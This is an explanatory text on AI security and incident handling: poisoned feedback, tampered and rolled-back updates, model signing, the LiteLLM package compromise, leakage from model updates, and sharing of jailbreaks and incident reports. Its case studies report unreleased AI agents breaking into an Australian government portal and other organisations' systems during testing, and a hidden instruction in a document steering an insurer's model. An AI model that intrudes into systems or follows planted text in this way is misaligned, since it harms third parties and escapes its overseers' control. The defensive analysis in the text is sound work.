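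Feedback can also mislead a model when nobody intends it to, as users' thumbs-up ratings probably did with GPT-4o. The insurer's fraud model has a similar weakness. If the insurer retrains it every month and counts every paid claim as honest, each fraud that got through becomes a training example of an honest claim. After a gang succeeds a few times, its next claims look more normal to the model.

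Operators can limit the damage by capping how much any one account contributes. At five ratings per account, an attacker needs 200 accounts to submit 1,000 ratings. Operators can also record where each example came from, which lets them remove a bad batch and retrain. NCSC suggests having a person check the updated model whenever it differs from the old one by more than a set amount. The A/B test of GPT-4o showed that such a comparison needs test cases that did not come from the feedback itself. The comparison may still miss a poisoned filter if the test cases do not include the kind of text the attacker chose.

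### Checking that an update is genuine

Operators also have to protect the update channel, which delivers repairs to their machines. Someone who controls this channel can replace a filter or a model without having to defeat it. Software updates normally rely on four checks of a small file, the list, in which the publisher describes the current release.

| Check | What it establishes | What an attacker could still do |
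|---|---|---|
| Hash | The download is identical to the file on the list | Replace both the download and the list |
| Signature | Somebody with the publisher's private key approved the list | Present an old list with its genuine signature |
| Version number | The list is no older than the last one this machine accepted | Keep presenting the same list and hide newer ones |
| Expiry date | The publisher approved the list recently | Hide a new release until the old list expires |

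The publisher signs a release with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. The signature on an old release stays mathematically valid forever, so an attacker could replay that release as an update.

Suppose the insurer runs a downloadable filter on its own machines. Version 7 misses a jailbreak that version 8 blocks. An attacker who controls a mirror, one of several sites that distribute copies, offers the insurer version 7 with its original list. The hash matches and the signature is genuine.

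The Update Framework (TUF) prevents this. It is an open specification begun in 2009, building on earlier research that had found security flaws in all popular Linux package managers. The updating software in TUF works through a chain of signed files:

1. It starts from trusted "root" keys that came with the software. These determine which other keys may sign each kind of file.
2. It downloads a small timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
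3. The timestamp file contains the hash of a snapshot file, which gives the current version number of every list. The software rejects the snapshot if any of these numbers has gone down.
4. It checks the list in the same way, then downloads the update and compares its hash with the one on the list.

The defence depends on which version the machine already has. If it has version 8, the old timestamp file carries a lower number than the last one accepted, and the software reports a rollback attack. If it still has version 7, the software can't detect the attack by comparing numbers, because the attacker is repeating a file the machine has already seen. TUF's *Security* calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The expiry date limits how long it can last. If each timestamp file is valid for one day, the attacker can hide version 8 for at most about a day before the software reports a problem.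 A newly installed machine has no earlier numbers to compare, so it also depends on the expiry date.

The check alerts staff that they need to get the missing update some other way. It doesn't deliver the update itself, because an attacker who controls the connection can always block it.

Daily signing requires a key on a machine that is always connected, where thieves can reach it more easily. TUF therefore gives this timestamp key very little power. Somebody who steals only that key cannot approve a malicious file, because approving software requires separate keys that stay offline. The publisher can also require approval signatures from, say, two of three people.

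These rules still let an operator deliberately return to an earlier release after a bad update. The publisher signs a new, higher-numbered version of the list that points to the old file. An attacker cannot do this without the publisher's keys.

These protections work only if the software implements them correctly. Enginsight lists a flaw in go-tuf, one implementation of the framework. For some files, go-tuf compared each new version number with zero instead of the number it had previously accepted, so the check always passed. An operator can test for such a fault by offering its own updater an old, validly signed release, which the updater should refuse.

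### What a model's signature proves

A downloadable model consists of many files, including the weights, configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, for signing these files together. The publisher calculates a hash for each file, puts the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. If someone swaps only the tokenizer, verification fails. The signature is a separate file, so the publisher can add it without repackaging the model.

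NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. OpenSSF has also integrated the standard into Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models. A signature protects users only if they check it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends verifying a model after download and again just before loading, since somebody could alter the files in between.

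The 2025 specification leaves model version metadata to a future extension. A valid signature therefore doesn't show that a model is current, and an attacker could substitute an old signed model that would still pass the signature check. A company can prevent this with The Update Framework (TUF), or with a registry of the exact versions it has tested and approved, which NCSC New Zealand recommends.

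A signature also does not show how a model behaves. If an attacker poisons the training data before the publisher signs the model, the signature will still be valid. A publisher can sign claims about the model, for example that it scored 95% on a safety test, but the signature only proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since. CoSAI acknowledges that performance, fairness and robustness depend on the training and need separate testing.

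### The LiteLLM compromise

Attackers may also steal the publisher's access. The LiteLLM software package lets an application call models from many suppliers through one interface, so it often runs on machines that hold the keys to those services. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of the package to the Python Package Index (PyPI), where most Python programmers get their packages.

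LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the theft of its publishing credentials to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that it used when building releases. The attackers bypassed the normal release process and uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI. The malicious code searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch (2026), which first reported the attack, says that one version contained the code in a file that ran automatically.

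PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. After the upload, it took 1 hour 19 minutes for the first report to arrive and 2 hours 32 minutes in total for PyPI to block the package. LiteLLM puts the whole exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the index and breaks the time down into stages. LiteLLM's own advice also covers anyone who installed the package over a period of more than five hours.

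The malicious file would have matched a hash published by PyPI, because PyPI was distributing exactly what the attackers had uploaded. Users who had already pinned LiteLLM to a specific version were safe. LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, was unaffected because it pinned the versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations take whatever version is newest.

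People who had run the package were still at risk after it was removed, because the attackers might still have their passwords and keys. LiteLLM told them to replace every secret on the affected machines. It has since rebuilt its release process and begun signing its container images. PyPI recommends replacing long-lived publishing keys with credentials that expire quickly and requiring a person to approve each release.

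### Updating immediately or testing first

The LiteLLM attack shows the benefit of waiting before installing new releases. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a rule that makes the installer ignore packages published within, for example, the last three days. This would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of another package, telnyx, which PyPI blocked after 3 hours 42 minutes. The protection depends on someone else finding the malware during the wait. If every user waited, that work would fall entirely to the researchers who scan new releases.

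Delaying a security patch carries its own risk, because publishing the patch also shows attackers where the old version is weak. Suppose one release in 10,000 is malicious, and attackers with a working exploit for a known flaw have a 2% chance per day of breaking into an unpatched system. If they need two weeks to write the exploit, waiting three days to install the patch adds no exposure. If they need one day, the wait adds two days of exposure and about a 4% chance of a break-in, which is 400 times the risk of installing a malicious release.

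AI makes the second case more likely, because models that can exploit software flaws can start working on an exploit as soon as a flaw is published. The probabilities vary too much for a general rule, but operators can handle some updates differently from others. PyPI notes that two common updating tools already skip the cooldown for security fixes.

The 2023 guidelines call for AI systems to install updates automatically by default. This is reasonable for an urgent patch to the serving software, provided the patch passes a short automated test first and the old version is ready to restore. A new model should go through the staged release described earlier, even if it fixes a weakness. In the meantime, the operator can switch off the affected tool or narrow its permissions. Automated tests reduce the conflict between speed and safety for both kinds of update, because security tests that take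 two hours delay a fix much less than tests that take two weeks.

### What two versions reveal

An update can also expose the data used to make it. Suppose the insurer fine-tunes a model on last month's claim letters, and an outsider can query the model before and after. The two versions assign similar probabilities to phrases from their general training, but the updated version may assign a much higher probability to a phrase from the new letters.

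Zanella-Béguelin, Rühle and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, measured this with what they call a differential score:

score = sum over tokens of (probability in the new version − probability in the old version)

If a five-token phrase containing a customer's name averages a probability of 0.1 per token in the old version and 0.7 in the new, its score is 3. "Thank you for your letter" might average 0.8 in both and score zero. The researchers found that comparing the two versions could reveal surprisingly detailed information about changes in the training data.

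In *Updates-Leak* (2019), Salem and colleagues sent the same inputs to a model before and after an update, then trained a second model to infer the data used in the update from the differences in the answers. Two of their four attacks targeted updates that added one example, and aimed to infer its label or reconstruct it. The other two targeted larger updates, and aimed to estimate the mix of labels or reconstruct the whole set.

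Both studies predate today's large chat models, so they don't show how much a current supplier's update would reveal. The danger is greatest when a company trains on a small amount of private data, because a few records then account for most of the difference between the old and new versions. Offering both versions helps customers test an update, but it also makes the two easier to compare. Withdrawing the old version doesn't help against somebody who saved its answers. The insurer can remove names and claim numbers before training, hide token probabilities from users, and combine many months of data in one update. It could also use differential privacy, a training method that adds noise to limit the influence of any single record, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

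### Why nobody can recall released weights

A supplier that hosts its own model can replace it for every customer at once, but the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version. The old weights are files that work without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot turn them off and often has no list of the people who hold them. Sites that distribute the model can remove it, and companies that host it can move to the new version, but neither step affects copies on private machines.

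Signatures and expiry dates protect users who want the genuine current version of a model and run software that checks for it. They do not stop someone who has the old weights from skipping the check and continuing to run the old model.

Conventional software has the same technical problem, but its users usually want security fixes because the flaw endangers them. When a model's weakness is that it helps with harmful requests, the people most likely to exploit it have the strongest reason to keep the old copy. Many other users will keep it because they have built products on it and do not want to test a replacement.

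The weakness spreads further when other developers fine-tune a released model, compress it or merge it with another, then publish the result under a new name. The original developer's correction does not reach these versions, so each of their makers would have to repeat the repair. Signed records of a model's origin, which CoSAI recommends, could at least help makers discover that they started from a faulty model.

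The developer can therefore prevent such misuse only before it publishes the weights. It can first offer the model through its own service, where it can still repair the filters or withdraw access, and release the weights only after attackers have had time to attack it. This delay will not expose weaknesses that appear only when users retrain the weights, so the developer has to test for those separately by fine-tuning the model.

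## Sharing information about attacks and incidents

A developer who cannot recall a faulty model can still tell people about the fault, and operators can share what they know about attacks. After the prompt injection, the insurer could tell its model's supplier that hidden text in a repair estimate had steered the model. With the same information, other insurers could search their own logs for that document and for the outside address that received the file. Designers of such assistants could learn from a full account of the attack, and the customer whose file left the company needs to know that an outsider has it.

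### Four kinds of information

These messages go to different people and go out of date at different speeds. The time spans in the table are rough.

| Information | Usual sender | Who can act on it | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw: a way to make a system misbehave | Outside researcher or developer | Developers of the affected models; deployers who can narrow permissions | Until the repair, which for a model may take months |
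| Attack indicator: an address, file fingerprint, payment detail or prompt template | Operator that has seen the attack | Other operators with searchable logs | Hours to weeks, because attackers can change it |
| Incident account: what happened and why | Operator or investigator | Designers, regulators, other operators | Years |
| Warning to a victim | Whoever discovers the intrusion | The victim, and often nobody else | Hours or days, while the intruder may still have access |

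A yearly bulletin is a good place to publish an account of an incident, but it is too slow for reporting a stolen password. An account is still worth reading if it takes three months to get right, whereas a victim needs only a two-line message to start replacing passwords.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes incident reporting from incident response. Reporting is one-way, typically from a company to an authority, within a set period after the event. Response happens in real time and involves the affected parties. A company can therefore meet its duty to report to a regulator while the affected parties are still unaware of the incident.

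### One attack, several models

Sharing news of a flaw is most useful when the same attack works on several companies' models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) computed strings of text that made open-weight models answer harmful requests, then tried the strings on commercial models. The attacks worked up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of the time on Google's PaLM 2, but about 2% of the time on Claude. Those models are long out of date, but attacks have continued to transfer between models. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for reports of software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, published one note on two jailbreaks that worked on services from several large AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

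Sharing discoveries could shorten the time that companies are exposed to attack. Suppose six companies' models have the same weakness, and each company is equally likely to discover it on any given day, with an average wait of 30 days. If they keep their discoveries to themselves, they are exposed for an average total of 6 × 30 = 180 company-days. The first discovery comes after 30/6 = 5 days on average. If that company tells the others immediately and all six repair their filters that day, the total falls to 6 × 5 = 30. If the message takes three days to arrive, the first company is exposed for 5 days and the other five for at most 8 days each, so the total is at most 5 + 5 × 8 = 45.

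Sharing saves less if all six learn of the attack from the same public post, since they would have found it at about the same time anyway. It saves the other five nothing if the weakness exists in only one model.

### The channels and how much they carry

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported non-profit. Its director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By March 2025, all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information, according to the forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers flaws such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

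In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Members had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. But the Forum's *Progress Update* does not give the number of exchanges, any examples or the typical delay, so outsiders cannot tell how active the channel is.

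Many developers are also not members of the Forum, including those of the leading Chinese open-weight models. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. Its definition of a threat covers attempts to break into or manipulate a model. An agent that breaks into somebody else's website fits the Forum's categories only loosely, under the "model autonomy" capability, and the website's owner is unlikely to be a member.

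The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a broader channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security, to pass AI security warnings between critical industries. Banks and power companies have had similar centres for years. The plan set no date or budget for the new centre, and the Forum's update seven months later does not mention it, referring only to related channels that may "emerge".

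Founding a centre doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The same department runs an automated exchange of cyberattack indicators, and its inspector general found that the number of indicators shared there fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an incident-sharing scheme for AI in October 2024. Organisations submit reports of attacks on their AI systems, and MITRE shares anonymised versions with a group of contributors. Confidentiality encourages companies to take part, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how much they submit. MITRE also publishes case studies of attacks in ATLAS, its catalogue of techniques used against AI.

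The public AI Incident Database has collected more than 1,000 incidents since 2020, mostly from press reports, and the OECD runs a public monitor that automatically identifies incidents in the news. Both are useful for learning what kinds of harm recur. They are less useful to a security team, because journalists rarely have the trace, the model version or the indicators, and an attack that no journalist hears about may never be recorded. The databases also use different criteria, as Rao and colleagues noted, so their counts cannot safely be added up or compared.

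### Why vulnerability numbers fit models poorly

Software teams identify flaws by their numbers in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). An entry names the product, lists the affected versions and usually points to a fix. Two teams can then be sure they mean the same flaw, and a scanner can list the machines that still have it.

CVE numbers work tolerably for the software around a model. CVE-2025-32711, for example, is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a crafted email could extract a company's data, and Microsoft closed it. A jailbreak of the model itself causes trouble in nearly every field of the form:

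- *Affected versions.* One pinned name can cover many configurations, as Ristea and Mavroudis found, so a name and date may not identify what the researcher attacked.
- *Identity.* A language model can write hundreds of variants of one jailbreak. A number for each variant would swamp the catalogue, while one number for the whole technique might stay open for ever.
- *Reproduction.* An attack that works three times in ten will fail on the first attempt for most of the people who check it.
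- *Severity.* The same weakness is a nuisance in an assistant that suggests recipes and a serious matter in one that can mail customers' files.
- *Fix.* A retrained filter may stop 95% of attempts, and the form has no natural entry for a flaw that is 95% closed.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate system for outsiders to report flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only conventional security holes, and would promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone whose system might be affected.

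The last proposal would make the biggest difference to the insurer. Today, a researcher who discovered the trick with the repair estimate would probably tell the insurer, which can restrict its mail tool but can't retrain a model it rents. The supplier may never hear of it, and a second supplier whose model has the same weakness won't either. A coordinator could inform the insurer and both suppliers.

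The standard report could also account for chance by including the number of attempts as well as successes. If an attack worked in 12 of 200 attempts, a developer can estimate how many times to retry it before concluding that the flaw is gone. If the true success rate is 6%, the developer would need about 50 failures in a row for 95% confidence.

The promise of legal protection binds only the company that makes it, so a prosecutor or another company could still take action. Broader programmes will also attract more false and trivial reports that someone has to read.

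### The Australian portal

The best-documented case of a late warning involves the Australian government. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. After failing to get past access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site run by the agency Services Australia.

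There it found a way to make the server run its commands. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. OpenAI's review also found activity on two state systems. In Victoria, agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system. In New South Wales, a model had received configuration data and logs through a public crime-mapping tool.

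Documents tabled in parliament on 23 November give most of the chronology. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the intrusion to the early morning of 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

| Date | OpenAI | Australian government |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent enters the portal; nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| 12 August | Security team has documented the intrusion by this date | Unaware |
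| 1 September | Chief executive Sam Altman meets the deputy prime minister and does not mention it | Unaware |
| 10 September | Emails a public inbox for security tips | Email unread |
| 11 September | Offer of a briefing stands | Staff read the email in a daily sweep |
| 15 September | | Confirms the flaw; tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
| About 19 September | | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it |
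| 22 September | Briefs officials | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Altman speaks to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | Albanese makes the breach public |

The email came 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI did not know about the intrusion for the first 55 of those days but knew for the remaining 29. Services Australia contacted the company 12 days after the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Until a briefing that same day, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*.

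The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Anyone who trusted the email had less reason to replace passwords immediately. According to Guardian Australia's reporting, as relayed in Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, OpenAI's lawyers and security staff used AI to draft parts of the email, and people checked the result. The use of AI attracted some ridicule, but it would hardly matter if the email had been prompt and correct.

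OpenAI first explained the 29 days by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It then apologised for both the intrusion and the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had meant to give a full account at the end of its investigation and should have shared preliminary findings sooner. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said OpenAI had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised immediate notice in future, regular updates, and a review of agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

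On 16 September, six days after emailing the Australian agency, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six cases that did not include this incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases that affect a third party go on a "Slow Track", though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Delaying publication is reasonable because a public notice could lead other attackers to an unfixed vulnerability, but that does not justify delaying a private message to the affected system's owner.

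Government agencies had themselves failed to detect the intrusion, and Albanese's inquiry was to examine why. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the inbox, admitted that staff could manage it better. They checked it once a day, and it attracts hoaxes. An operator that wants quick warnings needs an address that somebody monitors at all hours, and a sender that gets no reply within a day should telephone.

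The harm was small. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive", and the government had since published it. But the flaw had let an outsider run commands on a government server without a password, and anyone else who found it could have done the same throughout the 84 days.

### What the law requires

When the agent entered the portal, no law clearly obliged OpenAI to tell Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a duty, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Rules elsewhere set deadlines for reporting some AI incidents:

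| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority in the country of the incident | Little practical effect before December 2027, when the rules for most high-risk systems begin |
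| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident involving one of the most capable models | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Voluntary; it spells out a binding duty in the Act to report without undue delay |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident: injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or certain deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
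| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

SB 53 would probably not have covered the portal incident, because nobody was hurt and there are no reports that the agent deceived OpenAI. The European code covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but whether it covers an internal model's attack on a server in Australia is uncertain at best.

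A 15-day limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before the email and five days before Altman met Marles, and a five-day limit on 17 August. Neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI knew, because each deadline in the table starts when the company learns of the incident, or later. None of the four rules requires the company to inform the victim. Data protection laws often do, but only when personal data are involved, and the portal held aggregate statistics.

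Australia's legislation is pending. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, though it has not released the review's findings. On reporting, the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese, however, presented mandatory reporting as settled.

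The Australian government plans to create a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly", and intends to introduce the bill in 2027, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government is also considering making it a crime not to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. Police have not opened an investigation into the portal case and say they received no formal report of a crime.

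### Questions from Congress

At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards said his company would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Its record partly supports him. Within four days of starting to search its old tests, Anthropic notified the three organisations its models had broken into, but the earliest intrusion had happened about three months earlier.

Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, pressed Anthropic about those months in a letter of 2 September. He had sent questions in August and found the answers insufficient. He wrote that nothing in the answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had noticed unexpected outgoing traffic before 23 July, whether network logs existed, and who was responsible for reviewing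 them.

Those are the right questions for a security team as well as a politician. If nobody kept network logs, the remedy is to record them. If the logs existed and nobody read them, Anthropic needed an alert. If somebody saw the traffic and did not escalate it, as happened at OpenAI after a team noticed unauthorised messages from the company's agents in late May, the problem was how people judged the warning.

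Casar also asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its permitted environment, and whether Anthropic had told any authority or affected party. An answer to the first question would give a rate, which cannot be worked out from three selected incidents. He also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that these three were the only incidents. It could not, because its staff had found a fourth in August. The assessment Anthropic published later in September answered some of his other questions, including what its follow-up experiments had found.

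His demand that Anthropic release the logs is harder to grant in full because they contain working attacks and data from the victims' systems. Giving access to an independent reviewer such as METR, with which Anthropic had agreed to work, avoids most of the danger of publishing them, but the public then has to rely on the reviewer's judgement. Anthropic is also not obliged to answer a letter from an individual member.

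### Obstacles and remedies

*Liability.* A company that reports an incident gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute it, and a new offence of failing to prevent harm would increase that legal risk. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The effect on reporting depends largely on the terms of that protection. If any report qualified, a company could protect itself by sending a vague email. If an honest mistake in an early report forfeited the protection, lawyers would advise waiting until every fact was certain, and the 29-day delay would happen again.

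Reporting in stages avoids much of this. The law could require companies to send a short first notice within a day or two, without penalizing honest errors in it, and then hold them responsible for the accuracy of a later full report. The European code already works in stages, with updates while an incident is unresolved and a final report afterwards.

*Competition law.* Rivals who meet to exchange information may face suspicion of fixing prices or shutting out competitors. The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements ensure compliance, and keeping exchanges to a narrow list of subjects helps. In the United States, a 2015 law shields companies that exchange indicators of cyberattacks from antitrust claims, but Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and has revived it only for short periods. Congress wrote it with network intrusions in mind, so a company can't be sure it covers a jailbreak.

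A shared list of suspicious customers raises a more serious competition problem than a shared list of jailbreaks. If one supplier wrongly flags an honest business and five others act on the flag, the business loses access to all six. Recipients should treat another company's flag as a reason to check their own logs, not as grounds for closing an account.

*Customer privacy.* Companies can often share a technique without sharing the conversation in which they found it. The insurer could send the hidden instruction and leave out the claimant's name and the stolen file. Indicators are harder to strip of personal data. Two suppliers might replace payment card numbers with codes and compare the codes, but these match only if both suppliers use the same secret key, and anyone with the key can test guesses. A 16-digit card number has about a billion possibilities once the bank's six digits and the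 final check digit are known, and a computer can try them all. A dishonest member could therefore recover the card numbers, although a casual reader could not.

A detailed account of a flaw can serve as instructions for attackers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Australia's home affairs minister said this time had fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. He didn't explain how the figure was calculated, but even if the true time is several days, an email about a flaw can no longer safely wait in an inbox over a weekend.

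Software researchers commonly keep a flaw secret for a fixed period, often 90 days, while the maker prepares a patch. If nobody can fully repair a flaw in a model, the attack may still work when that period ends. Sending the report to fewer companies makes a leak less likely, but it conflicts with the aim of including more of them. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a given report, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and about 39% with 50. A sensible compromise is to give working examples of the attack only to those who can repair the affected models and to tell everyone else which tools to restrict.

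### Evidence that sharing prevents harm

The Forum says that the shared information has supported its members' efforts to make their models safer. However, the Forum is an interested party, and it gives no example of one company's warning stopping an attack on another.

Individual cases provide better evidence. OpenAI's email came late, but after receiving it, Services Australia confirmed the flaw, closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. The agency had not found the flaw itself, so the warning almost certainly ended the exposure sooner. Nobody knows whether it also prevented another break-in. OpenAI's disclosure in July more clearly improved knowledge than reduced harm. Without it, Anthropic might not have searched for its own incidents, but by then the intrusions had already taken place. Early reports of the poisoned LiteLLM package probably prevented harm, because they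 led PyPI to block it within hours, while people were still downloading it.

Operators could more directly measure the benefit of sharing flaws. For each flaw reported to it, a company could record when the report arrived, whether its own model was vulnerable and when it made the repair, then count the later attempts that the repaired filter blocked. If a company blocked 300 uses of a jailbreak that it first learned of from a rival, that would be good evidence of a benefit, though some of the 300 might have failed anyway. The Forum could publish such totals without naming companies or describing attacks.
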